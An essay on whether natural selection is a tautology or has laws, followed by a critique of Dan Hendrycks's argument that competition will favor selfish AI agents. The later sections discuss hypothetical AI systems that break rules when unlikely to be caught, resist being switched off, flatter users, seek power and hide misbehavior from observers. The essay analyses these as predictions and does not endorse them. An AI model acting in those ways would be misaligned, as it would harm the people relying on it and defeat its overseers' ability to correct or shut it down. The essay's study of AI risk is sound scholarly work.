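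Elliott Sober drew the same distinction between sources and consequences in 1984, but he thinks biologists have general laws of both kinds. A consequence law, such as the formula for the moths, describes how a population will change given differences in fitness, however they arose. *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology* (Sober 1997) gives the example of Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem". Under this theorem, the average fitness of certain populations rises at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness (roughly, the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on). A source law describes the circumstances that produce differences in fitness.

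Sober was answering Alexander Rosenberg, who had argued that, with one exception, biology has no laws because life is too complicated. Rosenberg reasoned that selection favors whatever does a job, and many structures can do the same job, so animals that are good at escaping predators have little in common physically. Sober replied that the same is true of fitness. A fit zebra, a fit dandelion and a fit bacterium presumably share no interesting physical property, yet biologists have plenty of general results about fitness.

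That is a good answer to Rosenberg, but Fisher's theorem takes the fitness values as given. It applies equally to a population in which dark moths do better and one in which they do worse. Shimony's argument, like that of two later critics, is strongest when it concerns the sources of fitness differences.

### Hearts that pump and hearts that thump

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that there can be no general theory of which traits selection favors. One of their examples is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Suppose every animal in some early population that pumped blood also thumped, so that the two traits spread together. Biologists would still say that there was selection *for* pumping, and that thumping spread only because it accompanied pumping.

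Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini asked what could make such a statement true. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs their argument roughly like this:

1. If there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, then something must be true about what would have happened otherwise. For example, if the two traits had come apart, pumping would have spread and thumping would not.
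2. That could be true only if selection had a mind that could prefer one trait to the other, or if there were laws about which traits are selected for.
3. Selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on its context.
5. So there was no selection for pumping rather than thumping.

They think biologists can still write natural history, which explains how one event led to another in a particular lineage. They compare such accounts with the explanation that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because rain had made the ground too muddy for a cavalry charge. That explanation may be true even if there are no laws about mud and battles. They also compare being well adapted to being rich. People get rich in endlessly different ways, so there is little to say about what the rich have in common.

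Sober's main reply is that "selection for" is a causal notion. By his definition, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes members of that population to reproduce more successfully. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree that people can usually separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. To find out whether the whiskey or the ice in your drink is making you tipsy, you can try each without the other. Biologists test traits the same way. When two genes always occur together, biologists can disable one, then the other, then both, and see how the animals fare. Walton and Stevens's paper moths are another example, because a paper moth can be dark without being any hardier than a pale one.

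Sober also rejects the argument that, because a trait's fitness depends on context, no laws connect traits with fitness. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and everything else with mass, but this shows only that a law about the total force needs many variables. He anticipates the reply that the variables in gravitation are always masses and distances, whereas a trait's success might depend on soot, lichen or anything else, and says that this difference doesn't matter. He is right that dependence on context doesn't rule out laws. But mechanics was attractive as a model because its list of relevant quantities is short, and he hasn't found a short list for traits.

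Darwin's finches show that a trait's effect on fitness can depend on context. When a drought struck the Galápagos island of Daphne Major in 1977, medium ground finches with larger beaks survived better because they could crack the large, hard seeds that were left. In another drought, in 2004 and 2005, those with smaller beaks did better because a larger species of finch had since settled on the island and was eating the large seeds. So it isn't a law that drought favors large beaks, even on one island. But both results can be explained by which seeds a bird could get and open.

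### Whether mechanics is built any differently

Díez and Lorenzano (2015), in *Are natural selection explanatory models a priori?*, extend the defense of natural selection against Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini that they had published two years earlier. They argue that mechanics has the same structure. Following Thomas Kuhn, they say that *F* = *ma* is more the sketch of a law than a law, since physicists write a different equation for a falling stone, a pendulum and a pair of coupled springs. They arrange these equations as a tree, with *F* = *ma* at the top, broad kinds of force below it, such as those that depend on position and those that depend on velocity, and the equations for particular systems at the bottom.

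Their tree for natural selection starts with a principle much like Brandon's. If a heritable trait helps its bearers perform some useful function in an environment, it will become more common there, other things being equal. The function may concern survival, mating or fertility. Survival includes finding food and escaping predators, and animals escape predators by speed or camouflage, among other means. Particular cases, such as zebras and peppered moths, are at the bottom of the tree.

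Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini required laws of selection to describe what all adaptations have in common "as such". Mechanics would also fail that standard, because a spring's pull and air resistance have little in common except that both change how things move. Díez and Lorenzano add that the top principles of mechanics and natural selection are not as empty as "if something happens, it is because of something". Each specifies the kind of cause to look for, which is a force in mechanics and a useful function in natural selection.

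So biologists can offer more than histories. They have whole fields of theory that fall between the most general principles and the individual case, and Sober mentions work on foraging, cooperation and the ratio of males to females.

### Fisher's sex-ratio argument

In 1930 Fisher explained why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a generation of 60 males and 40 females will have 120 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males will average 2 offspring each and the females 3. A mother in the previous generation who had five sons can therefore expect 10 grandchildren, while a mother who had five daughters can expect 15. If mothers pass on a tendency to have daughters, that tendency will spread until daughters are no longer scarce. With 50 of each sex, sons and daughters both average 2.4 offspring, so neither kind of mother has an advantage.

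In general, if there are $N_m$ males and $N_f$ females who will have $G$ offspring in total, a mother with $s$ sons and $d$ daughters can expect this many grandchildren:

$$s\,\frac{G}{N_m} + d\,\frac{G}{N_f}$$

Whichever sex is rarer has the smaller number under the line, so each child of that sex is worth more.

The argument is a source law, because it describes a circumstance that makes one trait fitter than another. The advantage comes from the population's own mix of males and females, so unlike the claim about dark wings, the argument doesn't depend on soot, birds or any other feature of the surroundings. Shimony could answer that it is only arithmetic applied to the fact that everyone has two parents, and so is derivative, as he said such generalizations would be. But physicists also derive the law of falling bodies from more basic laws, and that doesn't make it useless.

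Fisher's conclusion holds only if mating is random, a son takes as many resources to raise as a daughter, and offspring inherit their parents' tendency to have more of one sex. Suppose a son takes twice as many resources, so that a mother who could raise 12 daughters could raise only 6 sons. In a population with equal numbers of each sex, she will have twice as many grandchildren if she raises daughters. This advantage disappears only when there are two females for every male, because each son then gives her twice as many grandchildren as a daughter does. In this case, selection equalizes the total resources that parents put into each sex rather than the number of each sex.

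The result also changes if brothers mate only with their sisters. Say a mother can raise ten young, each of her daughters can do the same, and one male can fertilize all his sisters. Five sons and five daughters will give her 50 grandchildren, but one son and nine daughters will give her 90. W. D. Hamilton worked out the theory of such cases in 1967. Many parasitic wasps whose young mate where they hatch do produce mostly daughters.

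A biologist who finds three females for every male in some species will therefore check Fisher's conditions rather than doubt the arithmetic. She will look at whether siblings mate with each other, whether sons take more resources to raise than daughters, and whether one sex dies younger. An even ratio needs checking too, because in mammals a father's sperm carry X and Y chromosomes in roughly equal numbers. That would give about as many sons as daughters even if selection had no heritable differences in sex ratio to act on. Species that break one of Fisher's conditions are a better test of the model, because it predicts ratios for them that this mechanism alone would not produce.

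### Selection models that are true a priori

Sober concludes that Fisher's model, carefully stated, is a mathematical truth and knowable a priori, meaning that its justification doesn't depend on observation. He thinks the same of many evolutionary laws. For example, if lions catch slow zebras more easily than fast ones, and nothing else makes zebras differ in fitness, then fast zebras are fitter than slow ones. Sober still counts such statements as laws because, unlike "bachelors are unmarried", they describe how a kind of system changes over time and what would happen in cases that never arise.

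This seems to be a problem for the schema reply, which relies on specific claims for its testable content. If specific models of selection are true by mathematics, they seem to have no testable content either.

Díez and Lorenzano answer that one can make a statement of the same sort in mechanics. If a stone starts from rest, nothing slows it down, and its motion obeys

$$mg = m\,\frac{d^2s}{dt^2}$$

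then after a time *t* it has fallen a distance of ½*gt*², which comes to about 19.6 meters after two seconds. That too is a mathematical truth. Sober had foreseen this answer. He replied that the statement about the stone has an empirical law, the equation, among its conditions, whereas in the biological models the conditions only describe the starting situation.

Díez and Lorenzano think Sober has left out some premises. To explain why fast zebras become more common, a biologist needs to know that zebras escape lions by running and that escaping predators helps them reproduce, and both facts can only be learned by observing animals. Even the link between having more offspring and doing better in the long run is empirical, since in some species parents do better by having fewer. They add that Sober has compared a general principle in one science with specific laws in the other. In both physics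 and biology, the specific laws are testable, but the general principles, *F* = *ma* and the principle of natural selection, are not testable by themselves.

They are more persuasive about the zebras than about Fisher's sex-ratio model. One of the premises they call empirical is that a mother's payoff from a child is the number of offspring that child will have on average. Sober told them he would rather say that a mother's fitness *is* her expected number of grandchildren. Put that way, the premise looks more like a definition than an empirical claim.

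The schema reply doesn't depend on which side is right. Sober puts the fact that lions catch slow zebras more easily into the "if" part of his statement, while Díez and Lorenzano treat the connection between running and escape as a separate law, but on both accounts the connection has to be established by observation. A trait-advantage hypothesis is the claim that the model's conditions hold in a particular population, and that claim can be false even when the model can't be.

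Biologists have had long disputes of this kind. One is over Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, which holds that most evolution at the molecular level is due to drift. Biologists disagree about how often real genes meet the condition for drift to outweigh selection, though, as Sober points out, nobody disputes the mathematics of that condition.

### Campbell and Robert's complaint

Campbell and Robert (2005), in *The structure of evolution by natural selection*, observe that philosophers had largely ignored the tautology problem for fifteen years, and deny that this was because anyone had solved it. They go through six reasons for thinking that someone had, and find all of them inadequate:

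- The principle of natural selection is only a rule of method.
- Scientific theories may contain tautologies.
- The principle covers less than people once thought.
- Theories are models and not exceptionless laws.
- Most philosophers accept that fitness is a propensity.
- Philosophers have given up the doctrines that tied the meaning of a scientific term or statement to measurement or verification.

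The schema reply draws on several of these, especially the idea that the principle is a rule of method. Campbell and Robert have a point, because a sentence can be a good guide to research and still be a tautology. But the schema reply requires only that some other claims be falsifiable, and the moth experiments tested several such claims.

They also criticize Brandon's law, which they think seriously misrepresents the structure of evolution by natural selection. They reinterpret the principle and would rather call it a model. Brandon's law predicts which of two organisms will probably have more offspring. It does not mention inheritance or any change in a population, so it could be true in every generation while nothing evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the principle as the last step in a longer account that also includes variation and heritability.

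Later formulations fill some of these gaps. In Sober's version, which Díez and Lorenzano quote, the fitter of two traits is expected to become more common if both are perfectly heritable and no other evolutionary causes are at work. Díez and Lorenzano's own version adds that the trait must help its bearers do something. These schemas are better because they make clearer what a biologist has to find out, but they too are untestable until someone fills them in.

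### Advantages invented after the fact

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the most famous complaint about how biologists fill in the schema. They accused many of their colleagues of dividing an animal into separate traits and inventing an advantage for each. If one proposed advantage turned out to be wrong, they would propose another. Gould and Lewontin compared such traits to the spandrels of St. Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left where arches meet beneath a dome. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had put up the arches to make room for them. The human chin may be a similar by-product of the way two parts of the jaw grow.

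Brady, in *Natural Selection and the Criteria by Which a Theory Is Judged*, agrees with Gould that natural selection, stated as a causal claim, isn't a tautology, but he objects that researchers can protect it from any test. An organism has countless relations with its surroundings, so they can always blame a failed prediction on one that nobody has examined. Brady compares this to saying that "if the right conditions occur, we will have a very good harvest" without specifying the conditions. He also quotes the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who wrote in 1975 that no biologist could reliably judge which characters of a species were useful, harmful or neutral. Hunt, in *Reconsidering the logical structure of the theory of natural selection*, argues that one can free the theory from circularity only by admitting that it doesn't yet predict as a mature science should.

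The usual reply is that a biologist must state the advantage, and test it, independently of the outcome it is supposed to explain. The explanation can still come after the outcome is known. Astronomers knew that planets move in ellipses before Newton explained why, and Fisher knew about even sex ratios before he explained them. Fisher's argument can be tested independently because it also implies that the ratio should be uneven where brothers mate with sisters. Someone who thinks the chin is an adaptation needs to specify what it does and find evidence that people with more prominent chins do it better. She also has to compare her hypothesis with the possibility that the chin is a by-product of growth.

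Brady's criticism is therefore fair wherever such tests are impossible or nobody has done them, as is often the case with extinct animals. Dobzhansky was right that biologists can't tell how a trait affects fitness by looking at it, but that is a reason to do experiments like Majerus's. Hunt is right about the distant future, which depends on mutations and environmental changes that nobody can foresee. But biologists do make predictions over shorter periods, such as that a virus will evolve resistance to a drug that doctors use widely against it.

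### How much of the comparison with Newton survives

Some philosophers have taken the comparison with Newton further than the schema reply does. In 1984 Sober treated selection as a force that pushes a population in some direction and combines with other forces, such as mutation and migration. Mohan Matthen, André Ariew, Denis Walsh and others have objected that only individual births, deaths and matings cause anything, and that "selection" is a statistical summary of them. The schema reply does not depend on how this dispute is settled, because it concerns only how scientists fill in and test a general statement. Díez and Lorenzano make the same point about their own comparison.

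The critics' arguments don't refute this more limited comparison. Shimony showed that a finished explanation may not need the principle as a premise, but he didn't show that researchers could do without it as a guide. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini gave no good reason to think that claims about which trait helped are never true. And if Sober is right that some models are true a priori, researchers can still test whether the conditions of those models hold.

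The comparison is misleading if it suggests that biologists have anything like a law of gravitation for traits. Díez and Lorenzano concede that generalizations about selection are often more local than those of physics, but answer that this has no bearing on whether we can know them a priori. They are right, but the locality matters a great deal to anyone who wants to draw conclusions about a case that nobody has studied. A physicist who has measured the stiffness of a spring can calculate the period for any weight she hangs on it, as long as she doesn't overstretch it. The claim that camouflage protects prey is general too, but no one can calculate from it how many dark moths the birds in a particular garden will eat. Fisher's argument carries over from wasps to mammals because it is mathematical, but a biologist still has to check that its conditions hold for each new species.

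## Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favors selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has made the best-known attempt to draw conclusions of this kind about AI systems that nobody has built yet. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he points out that people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity, and worked out the theory of evolution before they knew about DNA. He thinks we can likewise predict some basic traits of future AI systems without knowing how engineers will build them. He is mainly concerned with AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision, and predicts that the most influential ones will be selfish.

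### The steps of the argument

Hendrycks makes two main claims: that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. Written out more fully, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems differ from one another, later systems resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. (Factual claim)
2. Wherever these Lewontin conditions hold, natural selection operates. (Schema)
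3. The fitness of an AI system is the degree to which it propagates. (Definition)
4. A system behaves selfishly when it increases the spread of its own information, often at the expense of others. (Definition)
5. Selfish AI systems will spread more than systems that are altruistic toward people. (Factual claim, made up of several trait-advantage hypotheses)
6. Competition between companies and between countries will outweigh people's efforts to select safe systems. (Factual claim, and an auxiliary premise)
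7. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. (Conclusion)

He then warns that selfish systems more intelligent than people could be catastrophic for us. He allows that altruistic systems might be the fittest, or that people might keep control over which systems are fit, but he considers both unlikely by default. He urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure.

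### What the Lewontin conditions establish

The claim that AI systems meet the Lewontin conditions is easy to accept. Companies already offer many different models, and they copy what works for their rivals. Hendrycks adds that even a model trained from scratch usually inherits from earlier models, because its developers reuse architectures and datasets that did well.

Hendrycks shows that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions in general, but this is not enough to establish his conclusion, which is about selfishness in particular. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) distinguishes two readings of the conditions. On the first, a population that generally shows variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction will change in some traits. On the second, if the conditions hold for a particular trait, such as height, that trait will change.

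Hendrycks writes that the inheritance condition is met "as long as there is some similarity" between one system and the next. But a new model can share its predecessor's architecture without sharing its willingness to lie, since developers may have trained the two differently. Godfrey-Smith also points out that parents and offspring must be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. If every company's next model will be equally honest whatever its last one was like, then honesty isn't inherited in the sense that selection requires.

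Hendrycks thinks that natural selection is "assured given basic conditions", so the only question is how intense it will be. In his lecture slides, also called *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he presents this as an advantage over other arguments about AI risk, which leave open whether the hazard will arise. But selection has a direction as well as an intensity. If customers strongly prefer honest systems, more intense selection will eliminate the dishonest ones faster.

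### What "fitness" and "selfish" mean

Hendrycks defines fitness as the degree to which a system propagates, which is actual fitness. That choice is legitimate, but it means that calling a system fit can't explain why it spread. He usually states the third Lewontin condition as the factual claim that variants propagate at different rates. However, in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, a short version of the argument for *Time* magazine, Hendrycks (2023) wrote that "the fittest variants propagate more successfully", which is true whatever happens under his definition of fitness.

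The definition is also a problem for the title of his paper, which compares AI systems with humans rather than selfish AI systems with altruistic ones. Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that natural selection favors AI over people. But a person's biological fitness is measured by their number of descendants, and a worker who loses her job to a machine may have fewer children than she otherwise would, or more, or the same number. Hendrycks gives good reasons to expect that machines will outperform people at many tasks, but this doesn't show that they will be fitter.

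The word "selfish" matters more. In the paper, selfish behavior is behavior that "increases propagation, often at the expense of others". The word "often" leaves room for behavior that hurts nobody, so we can distinguish two senses:

- A system is selfish in the propagation sense if it increases the spread of its own information, whether or not this harms anyone.
- A system is selfish in the harm sense if it pursues its own survival, power or resources at the expense of people.

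A translation program that spreads because it translates well is selfish only in the propagation sense, while one that spreads by blackmailing its users is selfish in both senses. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he uses "selfish" and "altruistic" to describe the propagation of information, not anyone's wellbeing. He adds that he often calls AI systems selfish if they are altruistic toward each other but not toward people.

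Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" broadly. He writes that an AI system has behaved selfishly if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, or if it helps engineers build a more capable but less interpretable successor. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats both examples and adds that such a system may not know what a human is. Hendrycks is right that harm doesn't require malice. But by this standard tractors were selfish too, because they replaced farm workers, and classifying them that way wouldn't have helped anyone in 1920 predict whether they would be good for people.

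In the propagation sense, selfish systems spread more almost by definition, since a behavior counts as selfish because it tends to help the system spread, though it can fail through bad luck. But then the conclusion that AI systems will be selfish gives us no reason to fear them. We would have reason to fear systems that are selfish in the harm sense, but it isn't obvious that those systems will spread. A reader who accepts the claim about spreading because of the propagation sense, and then the warning because of the harm sense, has confused two meanings of "selfish". To support the warning, Hendrycks has to show that specific harmful traits help AI systems spread.

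### The traits that Hendrycks expects to spread

One of Hendrycks's examples from nature shows what such a claim should look like. Male lions sometimes kill cubs that other males fathered, and he cites an estimate that this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. Killing the cubs makes their mother ready to mate again sooner, so the killer can father more cubs than a male who spares them, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. This hypothesis specifies which males are competing and why one kind fathers more cubs, and a biologist can check it by recording when lionesses mate.

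He also proposes causal routes for AI systems, and four of them do most of the work:

| Trait | Why it would spread, according to Hendrycks | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker constraints | An agent that is willing to break a rule has more options | Customers, insurers or courts penalize agents that would break it |
| Being hard to switch off | People deactivate the systems that are easy to deactivate, and the others remain | Buyers prefer systems they can switch off |
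| Seeming useful | People adopt and reward systems that appear to help, even if they don't | Users can find out which systems really help |
| Seeking power | Resources help an agent achieve its owner's goals and influence people to keep using it | People notice and shut it down, or the effort costs more than it brings in |

**Weaker constraints.** A constraint is a limit on what an AI system will do or is allowed to do. Hendrycks compares an agent under the rule "never break the law" with one that obeys only when it might get caught. Suppose an agent earns $10 on every job, and one job in a hundred offers an extra $200 for breaking the law, with a 10 percent risk of getting caught and losing $1,000. Breaking the law is then worth $80 on average (0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000). Over a hundred jobs, the law-abiding agent earns $1,000 and the unconstrained one averages $1,080. If the risk were much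 higher, a shrewd agent would obey the law and still earn $1,000, so the extra option never seems to lower an agent's earnings.

Willingness to cheat can hurt an agent if other people know about it. If one customer in ten refuses to deal with an agent that would cheat, the unconstrained agent earns $972 and falls behind. Hendrycks's argument requires that people don't detect the bad behavior, and his summary of the paper includes this condition. Whether they will detect it is a factual question, and the answer will differ between, say, an agent that writes advertisements and one that audits bank accounts.

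Hendrycks writes that "by definition" an AI that doesn't preserve itself will be less likely to propagate. That isn't true by definition, because surviving and leaving copies are different things. A Pacific salmon, for example, dies soon after it spawns. A chess program that does nothing to prevent its own deletion may be on millions of phones because people like it and it is easy to copy. A hospital might buy more copies of an AI system because the staff can switch it off.

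Hendrycks's own history of web browsers includes a test of the idea. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites worked only with it. Being hard to remove may have kept the browser in use longer, but people still moved to better ones, and Microsoft retired it in 2022.

In *Time*, Hendrycks gives a better reason for the prediction that "we will select against AIs that are easy to turn off". If people build AI systems into power grids and other infrastructure, turning them off may become too expensive. This claim about costs and dependence could be true in one industry and false in another, so it needs to be checked, though the words "by definition" suggested otherwise.

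Hendrycks lists real usefulness first among the traits that AI systems are likely to share, so he thinks selection will favor some good traits. But he worries that systems may also succeed by only seeming useful, because developers reward them for answers that people believe to be true. Once a system knows more than those people do, it may earn more reward by telling them what they expect to hear. Whether it does depends on how well users can tell good advice from flattery, which researchers can test by experiment.

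**Seeking power.** Hendrycks is more careful on this point in the appendix than in the main text. He denies there that selfishness entails power-seeking, collusion or even self-preservation, because each can reduce an agent's fitness. An agent that hoards everything may do worse than one that gives up resources to create helpers, and an agent may do best by sacrificing itself to save others that carry similar information. He mentions that elephants evolve to be smaller where there are no predators. He also criticizes older stories about an AI system that takes over the world to make paperclips, because that obsession would be a handicap against rivals without it.

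These sensible points count against any quick inference from "natural selection operates" to "AI systems will seek power". They also contradict the claim that self-preservation helps by definition.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks supports his use of Darwin's theory outside biology with an equation that George Price published in 1970. He notes that it doesn't mention genes, and writes that each of the Lewontin conditions is "formally justified" by it. To apply it to AI systems, we can give each agent a score *z* of 1 if it is constrained and 0 if it isn't. Biologists score the presence or absence of a gene in the same way, as in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*. Let *w* be the number of copies an agent leaves. Then

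$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

A bar means the average for the population, so $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the constrained share from one generation to the next. Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance of copies and constraint, is positive if constrained agents leave more copies than unconstrained ones and negative if they leave fewer. In the last term, E means an average, and Δ*z* is the difference between an agent's score and the average score of its copies. If copies always keep their parent's constraints, this term is zero. *Price's equation made clear* describes the covariance as the effect of selection and the last term as the effect of transmission.

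Anyone can derive the equation without studying a single organism or computer. Write *z′* for the average score of an agent's copies. An agent with three copies counts three times in the next generation, so the new average score is E(*wz′*) divided by $\bar{w}$. Therefore

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{E}(wz') - \bar{w}\bar{z} = \big[\mathrm{E}(wz) - \bar{w}\bar{z}\big] + \mathrm{E}\big(w(z'-z)\big)$$

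The part in square brackets is the definition of covariance, and *z′* − *z* is Δ*z*, so the equation is an identity. It holds for any two generations, whatever happens to them.

To apply this to Hendrycks's argument, suppose there are 100 agents, half of them constrained. In one market, buyers look only at results, and constrained agents leave an average of 1 copy each while unconstrained agents leave 1.5. The next generation has 50 constrained agents and 75 unconstrained ones, so the constrained share falls from 50 to 40 percent. In another market, insurers refuse to cover unconstrained agents, which reverses these averages, and the constrained share rises to 60 percent.

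A third case uses the last term of the equation. Buyers again look only at results, but developers add constraints to 25 of the 75 new copies of unconstrained agents. This brings the total number of constrained agents to 75 out of 125.

| | Buyers look only at results | Insurers refuse unconstrained agents | Developers add constraints to a third of unconstrained copies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copies per constrained agent | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
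| Copies per unconstrained agent | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average copies, $\bar{w}$ | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*) | −0.125 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Transmission term, E(*w*Δ*z*) | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Change in constrained share | −10 points | +10 points | +10 points |
| New constrained share | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The equation holds in every column, so it can't be evidence that we live in the world of the first column and not the second. More intense selection wouldn't show which world we live in either. If the favored type leaves 3 copies instead of 1.5, the constrained share goes to 25 percent in the market that looks only at results and to 75 percent in the market with strict insurers. At the original rates, after ten generations, constrained agents would make up under 2 percent of the population in the first market and over 98 percent in the second.

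Some critics call the Price equation useless because it is an identity, and its defenders reply that these critics have misunderstood its purpose. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies the equation to songs that people learn from one another. Both sides of the equation contain the same information in different forms, and neither predicts what will happen in the next generation, when copying rates may be different. The paper still rejects the charge of triviality. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* suggests reading the equation as one of Thomas Kuhn's "generalization sketches", as Díez and Lorenzano read *F* = *ma*. The equation is useful to Hendrycks as a sketch because it separates the copying rates from the changes that developers make between versions, and a forecast about AI needs to estimate both.

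The table would miss the advantage of reproducing faster. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two. One type does so faster because its metabolism is more efficient, and it takes over even though both types leave the same number of offspring per parent. Suppose that every AI agent likewise produces two successors, but that unconstrained agents take one month to do so while constrained agents take two because of safety testing. After six months, each original unconstrained agent has 64 descendants and each constrained agent has 8, so the constrained share has fallen from 50 to 11 percent. Hendrycks expects the least constrained systems to improve the fastest, and this difference in speed would be one way for them to outcompete the others. But he would need evidence that constraints slow development by enough to matter.

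### Whether the trait causes the spread

The appendix to Hendrycks's paper gives a more exact version of the Lewontin conditions, which he takes from Godfrey-Smith with small changes. A trait evolves by natural selection if individuals vary in it, it covaries with how much information they leave behind, and the variation carries over without bias. The important addition is that the trait must help cause the covariance.

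Godfrey-Smith added this clause to rule out drift and traits that only accompany a useful trait, such as the heart's thumping. The Price equation can't be used to distinguish either from selection for the trait itself, since the covariance may be the same in all three cases. The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed separating selection from chance by comparing actual and expected fitness. Godfrey-Smith replied that this comparison measures how well the outcome matched the expectation, but doesn't settle what produced the outcome.

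The same thing could happen with AI systems. Suppose the company with the most computing power is also careless about constraints. Its models are the most capable, so they spread, and the constrained share of the market falls. The covariance is negative even though the company could add constraints without losing any customers. To find out whether constraints themselves slow a system's spread, someone would have to offer similar customers the same model with and without them, much as Walton and Stevens used paper moths to isolate the effect of wing color.

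Hendrycks deserves credit for including the causal clause, which sets a higher standard than most popular uses of "survival of the fittest" do. His own evidence must also meet that standard.

The clause about bias also needs checking. Godfrey-Smith offers his version as an idealized recipe that covers simple cases, and for many organisms it is reasonable to assume that offspring don't differ from their parents in any consistent direction. But AI developers change their systems on purpose between versions, as in the last column of the table, so the share of constrained systems could rise even if there is selection against constraints.

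### From Deep Blue to deep learning

Hendrycks's main historical evidence is that "the fittest models have had fewer and fewer safety properties". In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching 200 million moves a second according to rules its programmers had written and could inspect. Two decades later AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules, by playing against itself. It could easily have beaten Deep Blue, and the same method worked for other games, but its developers couldn't read its strategy from its code. Large language models also picked up abilities nobody had planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its developers had tried to make it refuse.

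This is good evidence that developers will accept less transparency in return for better performance. But AlphaZero is no more inclined than Deep Blue to deceive its owners or resist being switched off, so Hendrycks needs a further premise to show that systems will become more selfish as they become harder to understand. He could argue that harmful traits will go unnoticed in systems that people can't inspect. That is plausible, but it explains only how such traits could survive, not why they would have an advantage.

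The history also doesn't show that opacity caused deep learning to spread. Neural networks spread because they performed better, and they happened to be hard to interpret. Opacity has spread either way, but the cause affects what we should expect next. If opacity is only a by-product, a method that made neural networks interpretable without weakening them should meet little resistance, whereas developers would have a reason to reject it if opacity itself helped sell AI systems.

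Individual steps in the story also have other explanations. Deep Blue left no copies because IBM retired it after the match, which had nothing to do with its transparency. Stockfish, for years the strongest chess program, combines an explicit search, like Deep Blue's, with a small neural network that judges positions. Only the network fits Hendrycks's trend. ChatGPT spread faster than almost any product before it, even though its developers had added constraints. The constraints evidently didn't hinder it much, though this doesn't show that they helped.

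### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He called Hendrycks "a serious person" but couldn't see why Hendrycks found his own argument so strong. According to Cowen, Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and Cowen wanted to see an explicit model behind such a conclusion. Evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models, and he suggested two assumptions that any model of AI evolution should include.

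Cowen's first point is that people, at least early on, will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. He allowed that some people may choose ruthless ones but doubted that everyone would, noting that he doesn't try to hire ruthless employees himself. His second point is that people can use principal-agent contracts, in which the person delegating work ties the reward to the result. If AI systems don't mind risk, such contracts might get the best possible work out of them. If they do mind it, they will work less hard than would be ideal but still do a fair amount. If they shirk completely, people may stop investing in them, which is also a form of selection.

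Cowen thought neither idea played much of a role in the paper. This is a little unfair about the first, because Hendrycks says that useful products spread and that companies will adopt the most effective agents. He could also answer that a system can please people without serving them. The idea about contracts works only if an AI system wants something that people can give or withhold. But Cowen was right that Hendrycks never weighs these considerations against each other to work out which prevails.

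Even a very small model shows why this matters. Suppose, as before, that constrained agents leave 1 copy each and unconstrained agents leave 1.5, unless someone catches an unconstrained agent misbehaving and deletes it before anyone copies it. If this happens with probability *d*, unconstrained agents leave an average of

$$1.5\,(1-d)$$

copies. That is more than 1 only if *d* is less than one third. At a detection rate of 20 percent they average 1.2 copies and gain ground, and at 50 percent they average 0.75 and lose it. A real model would need many more variables. For example, an agent that can tell when people are watching would lower *d*. But someone who disagreed with the prediction would at least know what to measure.

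Cowen limits both of his assumptions to an early period, and Hendrycks also thinks people will lose most of their influence over AI after the early stages. They may therefore disagree less about today's systems than about later ones. *The Selfish Machine* similarly accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous, but doubts that even ruthless competition must favor selfish systems while people choose which ones to copy.

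The early period matters to Hendrycks's conclusion, however. He describes a loop in which selfish systems take control from people, and the loss of control lets more selfish systems spread. That loop can't start until selfish systems have become common or powerful, which has to happen while people are still doing the copying. He also describes a route in which companies give AI systems more and more control simply because it is efficient. That wouldn't require selfish systems at first, but it is a claim about how companies behave under competition, which needs separate evidence.

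### Later versions of the argument

Hendrycks has restated the argument several times without changing its structure. *Time* published a short version in May 2023, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* included the argument the following month. His 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, has a section on evolutionary pressures in its opening chapter and a longer one in a chapter on collective action problems.

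AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, a summary on the textbook's website, still predicts "selfish" AI systems by default. It defines selfishness as furthering one's own propagation "at the expense of others", leaving out the word "often" from the 2023 paper's definition. This is closer to the harm sense, so it makes the warning easier to justify but makes it harder to show that selfish systems will spread. The summary gives little support for the claim that they will. In its example of a trait that spreads, people copy models that seem more useful, which is close to Cowen's first assumption and doesn't on its own favor systems that harm the people who copy them.

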